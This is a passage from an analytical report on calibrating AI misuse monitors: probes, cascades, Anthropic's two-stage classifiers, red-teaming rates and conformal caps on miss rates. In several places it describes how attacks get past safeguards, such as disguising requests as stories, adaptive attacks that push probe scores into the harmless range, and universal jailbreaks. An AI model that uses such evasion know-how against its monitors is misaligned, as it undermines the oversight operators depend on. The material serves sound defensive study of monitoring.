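| Multi-turn attacks | 26.3% | 39.4% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
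| Rewritten attacks | 42.5% | 69.6% | 20.6% |

In a million requests with 100 short attacks, the 50-to-5 probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms and miss about 9 attacks. The 50-to-1 probe would raise about 2,100 false alarms and miss about 17 attacks, so it avoids roughly 600 false alarms for each extra attack it misses. As the formula predicts, someone who considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms should prefer the first probe, while someone who considers it only as bad as 200 should prefer the second. Precision is low for both, at about 1% and 4% respectively.

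The researchers chose the weights after seeing the results of each version. This is a sensible way to discover a preference, because few people can say in advance how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Choosing them this way also means the weight of 5 reflects a judgment about acceptable miss rates rather than an independent estimate of harm.

The weights also determine which monitor scores better. With weights of 50 to 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a weighted test error of 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. With weights of 50 to 1, the probe has 0.88% and Flash 1.32%. Flash gives the same answers in both comparisons because it only answers yes or no and has no threshold to adjust. The probe's threshold is chosen anew for each weighting, and the selected probe may also be a different one of the 100 trained copies. Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to the language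 models in some places and as better in others, but the main results support only the first description.

Some of the rates are imprecise. The percentages for hard benign questions are all consistent with a set of 149 questions, 10 of which the probe flagged, so its true false-positive rate on such questions could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

### Errors outside the validation data

Weighting the errors to set a threshold accounts only for the kinds of error that appear in the validation data. One of the simpler probes in the study averages its score over the whole prompt. With its threshold set this way, the probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of long ones, presumably because a short malicious request hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

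Another probe had the opposite problem and flagged too many harmless long prompts. It used only the highest-scoring tokens, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain some that score high by chance. It flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of long ones. Neither probe's failure could affect the choice of threshold, because the validation data had no long prompts. The selected probe avoids both problems by averaging scores over short stretches of the prompt and using the highest average. Training on long prompts also helps, but it took 22 times as much compute.

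The selected probe still misses between 2.4% and 42.5% of attacks, depending on the set. The paper's test error uses the simple average of the five miss rates, about 17%. An operator would see that rate only if attackers used all five methods equally often. Attackers who notice that stories get through will write more of them, and the miss rate will move toward 42.5% even if the probe and its threshold stay the same.

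### Capping false alarms instead

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer cyber-misuse probe, built at Reflection AI for its model Beam. The probe reads requests, reasoning and replies throughout an agent's session, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flags at most 1% of benign validation sessions, or at most 5% in a second version. They count whole sessions because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless one.

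| Cap on validation sessions | Harmful sessions caught | Benign test sessions flagged | Ordinary coding sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.2% | 0.98% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 94.1% | 5.44% | 0.56% |

The last column comes from 3,217 coding sessions in a separate collection. The probe flags these at about a tenth of the rate for the benign test sessions, many of which involve security work. A 5% cap on false alarms in difficult cases can therefore mean a rate of about 0.5% for ordinary programmers. But at the same threshold, the probe flagged 19% of the benign sessions from one supplier of test data, although that estimate is very uncertain.

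Google's weights could help choose between the two caps, but only after someone decides which sessions count as ordinary traffic. Raising the cap from 1% to 5% catches another 13.9% of harmful sessions. Under the 50-to-5 weighting, this is worthwhile only if detection rises by at least 10 points for each added point of false alarms. On the benign test sessions, false alarms rise by 4.5 percentage points, a ratio of about 3, so the weighting favors the 1% cap. On the ordinary coding sessions, false alarms rise by only 0.47 points, a ratio of about 30, so it favors the 5% cap.

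Unlike a weighted rule, a cap on false alarms doesn't account for how many more attacks a monitor catches by allowing more false alarms. With a 5% cap, a monitor may use the full allowance even if the last two percentage points catch almost no additional attacks, and with a 1% cap it may miss many attacks that a slightly higher rate would catch. Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits on false alarms when scoring their monitors, but found the results confusing because a tiny change in a rate could make the score jump.

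### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A probe with a single threshold classifies every request, even when the score is close to the threshold. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A language model classifies the requests that score in between.

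Cost is the main reason not to use the language model on every request. Doing so with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service, whereas the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model monitor. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models at about a millionth of the cost, and also proposed using them as a first filter.

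The cascade with the lowest error sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper version also had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The 8% figure conflicts with an appendix, which reports that about 3% of requests fall between the thresholds at the same setting. For a million requests, the two figures would mean about 80,000 language model checks or about 30,000.

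If the system sent a random 8% of requests to Flash, its weighted error would be about 2.59%, barely below the probe's 2.64%. The cascade does better because it chooses which requests to send, and many of the probe's mistakes have scores near its threshold. To find the two thresholds, the researchers started with Flash judging every request, then switched requests to the probe, starting with those that had the lowest and highest scores. At each step they chose the switch that added the least error per call saved. Some switches reduced the error, because the probe was right where Flash was wrong. The best cascade therefore uses Flash for only a small share of requests, and sending more makes the results worse.

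The second check is useful only when the probability of an attack falls between two thresholds, as with Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds for medical tests. Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, so the system should flag any request with at least a 0.1% chance of being an attack. On short prompts, an all-clear from Flash divides the odds of an attack by about 12. If the probe has already raised the probability to 2%, an all-clear lowers it only to about 0.2%, and the system should still flag the request. If the two monitors tend to make the same mistakes, as HIV tests can, an all-clear lowers the probability even less.

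The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than both of its parts is weak, though its saving in cost is much more certain. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and most of them overlap, and the researchers advise caution about the ranking. The intervals also aren't directly comparable, because the probe's shows how much the result would change if the researchers trained another 100 copies, while Flash's reflects only the limited number of test examples. The researchers plotted the cascade results by trying many thresholds on the test data itself, which tends to make the best setting look slightly better than it is. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter.

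The cascade also can't correct the probe's confident errors. An attack that scores below the lower threshold, for example because a story disguises it, never reaches the language model, Flash. A harmless request that scores above the upper threshold gets no second check either, whereas Anthropic's two-stage system sends high-scoring requests to a second classifier before refusing anything.

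## Anthropic's two-stage classifiers: a different error rate at each stage

A monitor with a single threshold can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms. With two stages, its designers can set the first threshold to let few dangerous cases through and the second to block few harmless ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

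### From a probe score to a refusal

The system replaces an earlier one that Sharma, Tong and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote a "constitution" of rules about permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples from it, and trained two classifiers on the examples, one to read the user's input and one to read Claude's output. The earlier system refused over 95% of test jailbreaks, compared with 14% for Claude alone.

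The new system judges whole exchanges, meaning the user's input together with the reply so far. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a language model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

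Both scores are logits, the totals before the squeezing function turns them into probabilities. The system refuses when the final score is above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0, the probe gives an exchange a score of 6 and the classifier gives it −2, the final score is 2.4. The system therefore refuses, even though the classifier alone would have let the exchange through.

The probe produces a score at every token, and a single refusal cuts off the rest of the reply. A long harmless reply therefore has many chances to cause a false alarm. To reduce this risk, the researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, and they take a running average when the probe is in use. They also gave the highest-scoring tokens the most weight in training. This weighting heavily penalizes confident false alarms and doesn't force the probe to flag the harmless opening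 of an exchange that becomes harmful later.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. Between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In a million exchanges, that means about 55,000 second checks and 500 flags for refusal, or about one flag per 110 escalated exchanges.

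The probe also reduces the compute the system needs. In a previous two-stage version, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second. It read all traffic and escalated about 10% of it, so it accounted for roughly 77% of the total compute. The probe uses almost no compute, and the second classifier now reads 5.5% of traffic. Together these changes cut total compute by a factor of about eight.

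### Which error each stage should limit

A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a run of the second classifier, and the user never notices. A miss at the first stage is final, because the second classifier never sees the exchange. The first threshold should therefore be low enough to catch nearly every harmful exchange. A false alarm at the second stage denies someone an answer, so the designers have to keep those rare. WHO applies the same reasoning to HIV tests, putting the most sensitive test first.

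For the previous two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system. They set the second-stage threshold so that the second classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

The table compares two invented systems, each checking a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. One has a lenient first stage and an imperfect second stage, and the other has a strict first stage and a second stage that makes no errors.

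| | Lenient first stage, imperfect second | Strict first stage, perfect second |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges escalated | 99 | 80 |
| Harmless exchanges escalated | 54,995 | 5,000 |
| Harmful exchanges refused | 94 | 80 |
| Harmless exchanges refused | 440 | 0 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 6 | 20 |

A perfect second-stage classifier can't catch the 20 harmful exchanges that the strict first stage let through. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) describes the same limit in software security, where a language model checks the alerts from a vulnerability scanner. The combined system can't detect vulnerabilities that the scanner misses, so the language model's job is to remove false alerts while losing as few true ones as possible.

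Misses at the second stage are also final. Of the six misses in the lenient system, one comes from the first stage and five from the second. Tightening the second threshold to avoid more false refusals would increase second-stage misses, however sensitive the probe is.

### What a flag rate of 0.05% bounds

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which is a flag rate and so includes correct refusals. With a prevalence of π, a detection rate of d and a false positive rate of f for the whole system,

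flag rate = πd + (1 − π)f

The same flag rate is compatible with very different systems. Each row of this table describes a million exchanges with 500 refusals.

| Harmful exchanges | Caught | Missed | False refusals | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0.05% | 0% |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 405 | 0.04% | 19% |
| 526 | 500 | 26 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

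The flag rate limits false alarms to 500 per million exchanges, so as long as harmful exchanges are rare, the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't limit misses, and precision could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The 0.05% is an average over all traffic, and people who ask about biology or chemistry probably face a higher rate. In an earlier comparison, the researchers set a probe and two language model classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers.

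How much a 0.05% refusal rate improves on earlier systems depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But Sharma and colleagues' 0.38% was the *increase* in refusals after they added the classifiers, and *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of that work, says the increase wasn't statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues also ran their own version of the original design, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The new system's rate is about a third lower than that. The previous two-stage version refused 0.036%, so the new system is slightly worse by this measure.

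A fall in the flag rate is equally ambiguous. When Anthropic launched a later model, Claude Fable 5, it said that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that they sometimes flagged harmless requests. It updated them in August 2026, and in testing about 85% fewer biology queries triggered a switch to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) presents this as a large reduction in false positives. But if more than about 15% of the original flags were correct, the update also let some harmful queries through.

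### Estimating prevalence from a flag rate

An operator who knows both error rates can work backward from the flag rate to the prevalence. Solving the equation above for π gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

π = (flag rate − f) / (d − f)

Subtracting f removes the flags that would occur even if nothing were harmful. Dividing by d − f then corrects for the harmful cases that the monitor misses.

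Suppose Anthropic's system detects 90% of harmful exchanges (an invented figure) and flags 0.05% of traffic. The estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate.

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated harmful exchanges per million |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 222 |
| 0.04% | 111 |
| 0.045% | 56 |
| 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.06% | −111 |

The last row is impossible, so a result like that would mean at least one of the rates was wrong. Errors in the detection rate change the estimate less. With a false positive rate of 0.04%, lowering the detection rate from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 111 to 125.

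At Pinterest, a language model labels a daily sample of posts to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks the rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* why false positives dominate such estimates. If the true share is 0.1%, a labeler with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 90% reports about 0.19%, and roughly half of the posts it labels as violations are harmless. Missed violations can lower the estimate by at most the miss rate, which is 10% here. False positives can raise it by a much larger proportion, because their number stays almost constant as real violations become rarer.

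Measuring a false positive rate as small as 0.04% to within 0.005 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 640,000 exchanges known to be harmless. Dobi and colleagues estimate both error rates on random samples of the same traffic, since a hand-picked test set could give the wrong rates. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

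Reviewing the flagged exchanges is often easier and doesn't require a separate measurement of the false positive rate. If reviewers found that 100 of the 500 flagged exchanges were harmful, dividing 100 by a detection rate of 90% would give the same estimate of 111 harmful exchanges per million. The operator would still need to know the detection rate on real traffic, which red-teaming doesn't provide.

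### What red-teaming measures

Anthropic paid outside testers up to $35,000 to find a way past the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an answer from a model without safeguards. They divided the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries the testers submitted.

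| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The newest system has the lowest discovery rate, but a single discovery is weak evidence. If discoveries occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 queries, which includes the rates of all three earlier systems. Even at the original design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce no more than one discovery about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the test conditions for both two-stage systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving testers practice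 questions with grading guides, and increasing the rewards for attacks that worked on every question.

A discovery rate of 0.005 per 1,000 queries doesn't mean that the system misses 0.0005% of harmful requests, because the denominator includes every failed experiment on the way to an attack and the numerator leaves out partial successes. If 10,000 of the 198,000 queries had each obtained a detailed answer to one forbidden question, the miss rate for individual answers would be at least 5%, but the discovery rate would be the same as long as no other attack had worked on six questions.

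The system could miss a larger or smaller share of harmful requests in ordinary traffic than in red-teaming. Most people who ask for forbidden information probably do little to disguise their requests, so the system may catch more of them. But once someone finds an attack that works, others can copy it. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and after that almost every request that used it might succeed until Anthropic fixed it.

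The discovery rate also depends on who tests the system. No participant in the paid program found an attack that got the previous two-stage version to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. Expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on most questions in a subject), using automated tools and substantial effort. Red-teaming is therefore better evidence of how much work an attack takes than of how often the system misses harmful requests.

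### Whether the two checks fail together

As with HIV tests, a second check adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Which shared mistakes matter depends on how the system combines the checks. If either check can block an exchange alone, shared misses matter, because a harmful exchange gets through only when both checks miss it. If the system blocks an exchange only when both checks flag it, shared false alarms matter, because a harmless exchange is blocked only when both checks are wrong about it.

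*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a system where both checks must flag a case. If their errors are independent, the detection rates multiply, and so do the false positive rates. For example, if the first stage escalates 10% of harmless exchanges and the second would flag 0.1% of all harmless exchanges if run alone, the two together should refuse 0.01%. But if the second stage's false alarms all fall among the escalated exchanges, the combined rate stays at 0.1%.

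Anthropic's previous two-stage version had roughly these settings and refused 0.036% of real traffic, which is more than we would expect if its two classifiers' errors were independent. This suggests that the classifiers shared some false alarms, but doesn't prove it, because some of the refusals were presumably correct and the 0.1% came from WildChat instead of Anthropic's own traffic.

The newest system mixes the two types. The classifier can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe scores low. But once the probe has escalated an exchange, a high probe score can make up for a low classifier score, so it helps if the two miss different harmful exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. The probe's scores correlated less with those of the classifier based on Haiku 4.5 than the scores of two language model classifiers did with each other. Averaging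 the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than using either alone.

This is good evidence that the probe adds information, but it doesn't show that the errors are independent. Two monitors can rank most exchanges differently and still miss the same few. The researchers trained the probe in this experiment to reproduce the scores of another language model classifier, so it may have learned some of that classifier's mistakes. They also used the test data to choose the weights for averaging, although equal weights did nearly as well.

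In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of fixed text-matching rules and four language model judges on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. The difference Yang found between pairs of these checks supports combining different kinds of monitor.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
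| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

For two checks with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the joint miss rate is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. For the two judges it is about 0.43, enough to make the joint miss rate nearly five times what independence predicts. Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but a formal test couldn't establish independence, and nobody in the study was adapting attacks to the checks. An activation probe is also less different from a language model classifier than fixed rules are, since both depend on what a neural network has learned.

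Monitors can miss the same cases because they share a flaw or because some cases are harder for every monitor. Either way, the operator can't treat agreement between two monitors as proof that both are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when two models consistently make the same mistake, there is no contradiction to detect, so error estimates based on agreement fail.

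*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested attackers who adapted to the safeguards. It put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, older model, and attacked each one separately and then all of them together. One was a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.93. It blocked none of the 100 prompts optimized against it, because the attack moved their scores into the range of harmless prompts. On Llama 2, which had stronger safety training, the probe blocked 49 of 100. A language model classifier provided most of the protection on Vicuna and cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attack still succeeded 19% of the time. These probes were simpler than Anthropic's and the models far weaker than Claude, so the figures don't carry over to Claude. But they show that low correlation on a fixed set of attacks may not last once attackers can respond to the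 probe.

Testing the safeguards separately also underestimated both error rates of the combined system. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards one at a time, leaving out the classifier, 47% of the harmful requests got past every one. When they attacked the six together, 57% got through. At least one of the seven safeguards, tested alone, led to a refusal on 60% of the harmless prompts, while all seven together led to refusals on 83%. Some safeguards changed the model's instructions or the prompt itself, and the combined changes caused refusals that no safeguard caused alone. Anthropic's second classifier doesn't alter the prompt, so it should avoid that problem, but its designers still have to measure misses and false alarms on the complete system.

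## Calibrating a monitor to miss few dangerous cases

Most of the thresholds described so far limit false alarms or weigh them against misses. Designers can instead cap the share of dangerous cases the monitor misses and use labeled dangerous examples to find a threshold that meets the cap. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method that can cap either the miss rate or the false alarm rate with a statistical guarantee. However, a strict cap on misses requires more dangerous examples than many designers have.

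### One threshold for every step

The monitor receives a score after each step of a model's output, where a step can be a token, a line of reasoning or a reply in a conversation. Schirmer and colleagues' scores measure safety, but this description uses scores that measure danger because they make the method easier to follow. The monitor compares every score with the same threshold and raises an alarm the first time one exceeds it. It misses a dangerous sequence only if no score exceeds the threshold, so designers can calibrate the threshold using only the highest score in each sequence, and the resulting error rates apply to whole sequences.

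Most of the scores come from external verifiers, separate models that judge the output. One verifier rates each step of a mathematical solution, and another, Llama Guard, rates conversations for harmful content. The researchers also tried a signal that takes less compute, the monitored model's probability for its least likely token in each step. With false alarms capped at about 30%, monitors that used the external verifier caught over 90% of wrong solutions from Mistral-7B, while those that used Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half. The study didn't include activation probes, but the calibration works with any score.

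### Two kinds of guarantee

Suppose the calibration set contains n dangerous sequences and a threshold misses m of them. The obvious estimate of the miss rate, m/n, tends to be too low because the designers chose the threshold using the same sequences. *Conformal risk control* corrects for this by adding one imaginary miss. It picks the strictest threshold for which

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ cap

With 99 dangerous sequences and a 5% cap on the miss rate, the threshold may miss four of them. If a new dangerous sequence comes from the same source as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The monitor misses it only if it ranks among the lowest five, which happens with 5% probability.

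This guarantee holds only on average. If designers repeated the procedure with many calibration sets, their miss rates would average at most 5%, but they have only one set, and the miss rate it produces may be higher.

The stronger guarantee limits the chance of that. Designers choose a confidence level, such as 95%, and use the observed misses to calculate an upper bound on the true miss rate. They then pick the strictest threshold whose upper bound is within the cap. For 99 sequences and a 5% cap, an exact binomial calculation allows one miss instead of four. Schirmer and colleagues use a slightly more cautious bound that allows none.

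The researchers tested the cap on misses with math problems, counting wrong answers as the dangerous cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Miss rates stayed within the caps for both models, but strict caps led to many false alarms, especially for Claude. The researchers link this to Claude's larger share of correct solutions. That share can't directly raise the false-alarm rate, which is calculated from correct solutions alone. Claude's mistakes may look more like correct work, or there may have been too few of them to calibrate the threshold without a wide safety margin. Both problems could also affect deception monitors for capable models, but the researchers didn't test the cap on those.

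### How many dangerous examples a cap requires

The smallest usable calibration set is one in which the threshold misses nothing. Setting m to 0 in conformal risk control gives 1/(n + 1) ≤ cap, so

n ≥ 1/cap − 1

Capping the miss rate at 5% takes at least 19 dangerous examples for calibration, and capping it at 1% takes at least 99. Hasan (2026) ran into this limit in *CRC-Screen*, which used conformal risk control to screen orders for synthetic DNA. With about 55 known toxins for calibration, the method couldn't support any cap below 1.77%. A 0.1% cap would have required 999 toxins.

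For the 95% guarantee, suppose the true miss rate is exactly at the cap. The probability that n independent dangerous examples include no misses is then (1 − cap)ⁿ. Designers need this to be at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − cap)

The result is 58.4 for a 5% cap and 298.1 for a 1% cap, so the caps require 59 and 299 examples. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) gives an explicit formula for the type of bound that Schirmer and colleagues use. With no observed misses, that formula gives the same numbers.

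| Cap on the miss rate | Dangerous examples needed for the average guarantee | Dangerous examples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The two guarantees differ a lot in small samples. With 19 examples and no misses, the true miss rate averages 5% across calibration sets, but it exceeds 5% in about 38% of them and exceeds 14% in about one in 20.

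With these minimums, the threshold is also fragile because it has to be below the score of every dangerous example. One unusual example with a low score can then cause many false alarms. Designers need 39 examples for the average guarantee, or 93 for the 95% guarantee, to allow one missed example under a 5% cap.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at the lowest score among 100 known harmful records, so it misses none of them. If the classifier hadn't been trained on those records, its expected miss rate on new records from the same source would be about 1%, and designers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 3%.

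The same formulas apply to a cap on false alarms, with harmless examples in place of dangerous ones. A 1% cap requires 99 harmless examples for the average guarantee and 299 for 95% confidence.

Harmless examples are far easier to find than dangerous ones. If 100 conversations in a million are dangerous, reviewers would have to read about 590,000 random conversations to find 59 dangerous ones. At ten minutes each, that would take about 98,000 hours, compared with about ten hours to find 59 harmless ones. Searching only flagged conversations would be much faster, but it would leave out the dangerous ones that the monitor misses, so the new threshold could be too strict to catch them.

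### Which error to cap

*Neyman-Pearson classification* means capping the rate of the worse error and then making the other as low as possible. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, show how to do this with any classifier that gives a score. They set aside half of the examples in the class that matters more, train on the rest, and then use the held-out half to choose a threshold that keeps the true error rate within the cap with high probability. They also tested the common shortcut of choosing a threshold that just meets the cap on the available data. With a 5% cap, the true error rate exceeded the cap in about half of 1,000 simulated data sets.

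One of their examples is forecasting state-led mass killings. Only 60 of the 6,365 historical observations preceded a mass killing. Setting aside half of those 60 leaves 30, so the lowest possible cap on the miss rate at 90% confidence is about 7%. The researchers suggest 20% as a reasonable cap for forecasters who want a false-alarm rate of at most 40%.

The method doesn't determine which error is worse, and researchers who build monitors disagree on this. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) cap missed attacks. They argue that a miss can expose the whole system, while blocking a harmless request mainly makes it less convenient to use. Their guardrail is a language model that answers only "block" or "allow", so it has no score threshold to adjust. They search for written instructions that keep the guardrail within the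 cap while it blocks as few harmless requests as possible.

On documents that may contain hidden malicious instructions, their adaptive search produced these results with GPT-4o-mini as the guardrail.

| Cap on missed attacks | Attacks missed in the test | Harmless documents blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 42% |
| 20% | 11% | 14% |
| 30% | 20% | 14% |

A simpler search met the 10% cap while blocking only 16% of harmless documents, but in four of the 12 settings tested it found no instructions that could meet the cap.

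*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) instead caps the false-alarm rate when flagging phishing emails, because false alarms determine how much work reviewers have. At a company that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, an extra half a percentage point in that rate adds about 250 reviews a day. The method calibrates its threshold on 2,000 harmless emails and no phishing. A 1% cap reduced Claude Sonnet 4's false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8% and its detection rate from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, because it used only ten different scores and the strict threshold had to exclude a large group of emails with the same score. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o for this use.

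Capping one error rate can give a poor result if designers ignore the harm from the other error. Suppose Jawad and colleagues' guardrail checked a million documents, 100 of them attacks. Tightening the cap on missed attacks from 20% to 10% would stop nine more attacks and block about 280,000 more harmless documents. That is worthwhile only if a missed attack is at least as bad as 31,000 false alarms. Designers could cap both error rates, but some monitors have no threshold that satisfies both caps.

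### Training a probe with a handful of dangerous examples

A designer with only a few dangerous examples may still be able to train a useful monitor. For a 2025 workshop paper, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes with as few as one to ten examples of the target behavior. They compared using many negative examples with using only as many negatives as positives. The larger sets had 1,750 negatives for recognizing spam from the activations of Gemma 2 9B and 340 for recognizing dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B.

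The table gives the average gain from using many negatives for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Detection is measured at a 1% false positive rate.

| Task and number of positive examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam, 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| Dishonesty, 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| Dishonesty, 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

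On the spam task, adding one spam email written by GPT-4o-mini for each real one also raised the detection rate by 10.4 points on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Adding 10 or 20 for each real one made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the generated emails. The benefits of extra negatives didn't clearly carry over to spam text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 but the detection rate fell by 3.1 points.

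These results help with training a probe but not with calibrating it to cap the miss rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't hold back any positive examples to choose the probe's settings, because someone with so few couldn't spare them. They measured detection on a separate test set that was half positive, which a designer with ten examples wouldn't have. If the designer used all ten for calibration, the lowest possible cap on the miss rate would be 9% on average, or 26% with 95% confidence. Using five for training and five for calibration would raise those caps to 17% and 45%.

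Calibrating the probe on its training examples would invalidate the guarantee, because a probe tends to give high scores to the examples it trained on. Synthetic copies don't help either, since 299 variations on ten cases aren't 299 independent cases.

### Meeting the cap without a useful monitor

A monitor that flags everything misses nothing, so it satisfies any cap on the miss rate. Weak monitors can come close to flagging everything. On *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of harmful content but flagged 85% of harmless content. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful content and flagged 10% of the harmless content.

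Calibrating a monitor to miss few dangerous cases can make it flag every harmless one. Hasan tested a screener that compared each protein with known toxins, using toxins from biological families that were absent from its reference list. These toxins had such low similarity scores that the screener had to flag every harmless protein to meet a 5% cap on misses. When it also used language model ratings and a comparison of text descriptions, it missed none of 138 toxins and wrongly flagged a harmless protein once in 276 tests. However, Hasan defined toxins by a database keyword, and the screener's inputs included each protein's keywords, which probably made the task easier.

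A cap can also be easy to meet because of its denominator. *CORA* (2026), which describes safeguards for agents that operate a phone, limits harmful actions to a chosen share of all actions. Like the residual risk in blood donation, that share depends on prevalence as well as the miss rate. If one proposed action in 10,000 is harmful, an agent with no monitor already meets a 1% cap. The calibration set for that cap could consist of 99 harmless actions, because the formula counts every action, not just dangerous ones.

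Even a true cap on the miss rate applies only to the mix of dangers in the calibration set. If 3% of the dangerous examples involve sabotage, a monitor could miss all of them and still satisfy a 5% cap. Preventing this would require a separate cap for each kind of danger, with 59 examples of each for 95% confidence in a 5% cap.

### When future dangers differ from the examples

Both guarantees assume that future dangerous cases come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Staged examples can easily violate it. A threshold calibrated to miss 5% of the lies that researchers instructed a model to tell would probably miss a larger share of lies from a model trained to keep a secret, since the deception probes did much worse on such models. The next section describes an audit in which calibration failed to transfer.

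Harmless traffic can change too. Bista and colleagues calibrated a classifier on emails from the company Enron with a 1% cap on false alarms, then tested it on harmless emails from another collection, where the false-alarm rate was 2.1%.

If researchers know how much new cases differ from the calibration cases, they can add that difference to the cap on the expected miss rate. Hasan estimated the difference between the calibration scores and the scores in each test with an unfamiliar family of toxins. Adding it raised the cap from 5% to between 24% and 49%, depending on the family. Hasan acknowledges that the estimate is approximate, so the true cap could be higher. The estimate also required scores from the new family, which an operator wouldn't have for a danger that nobody had seen.

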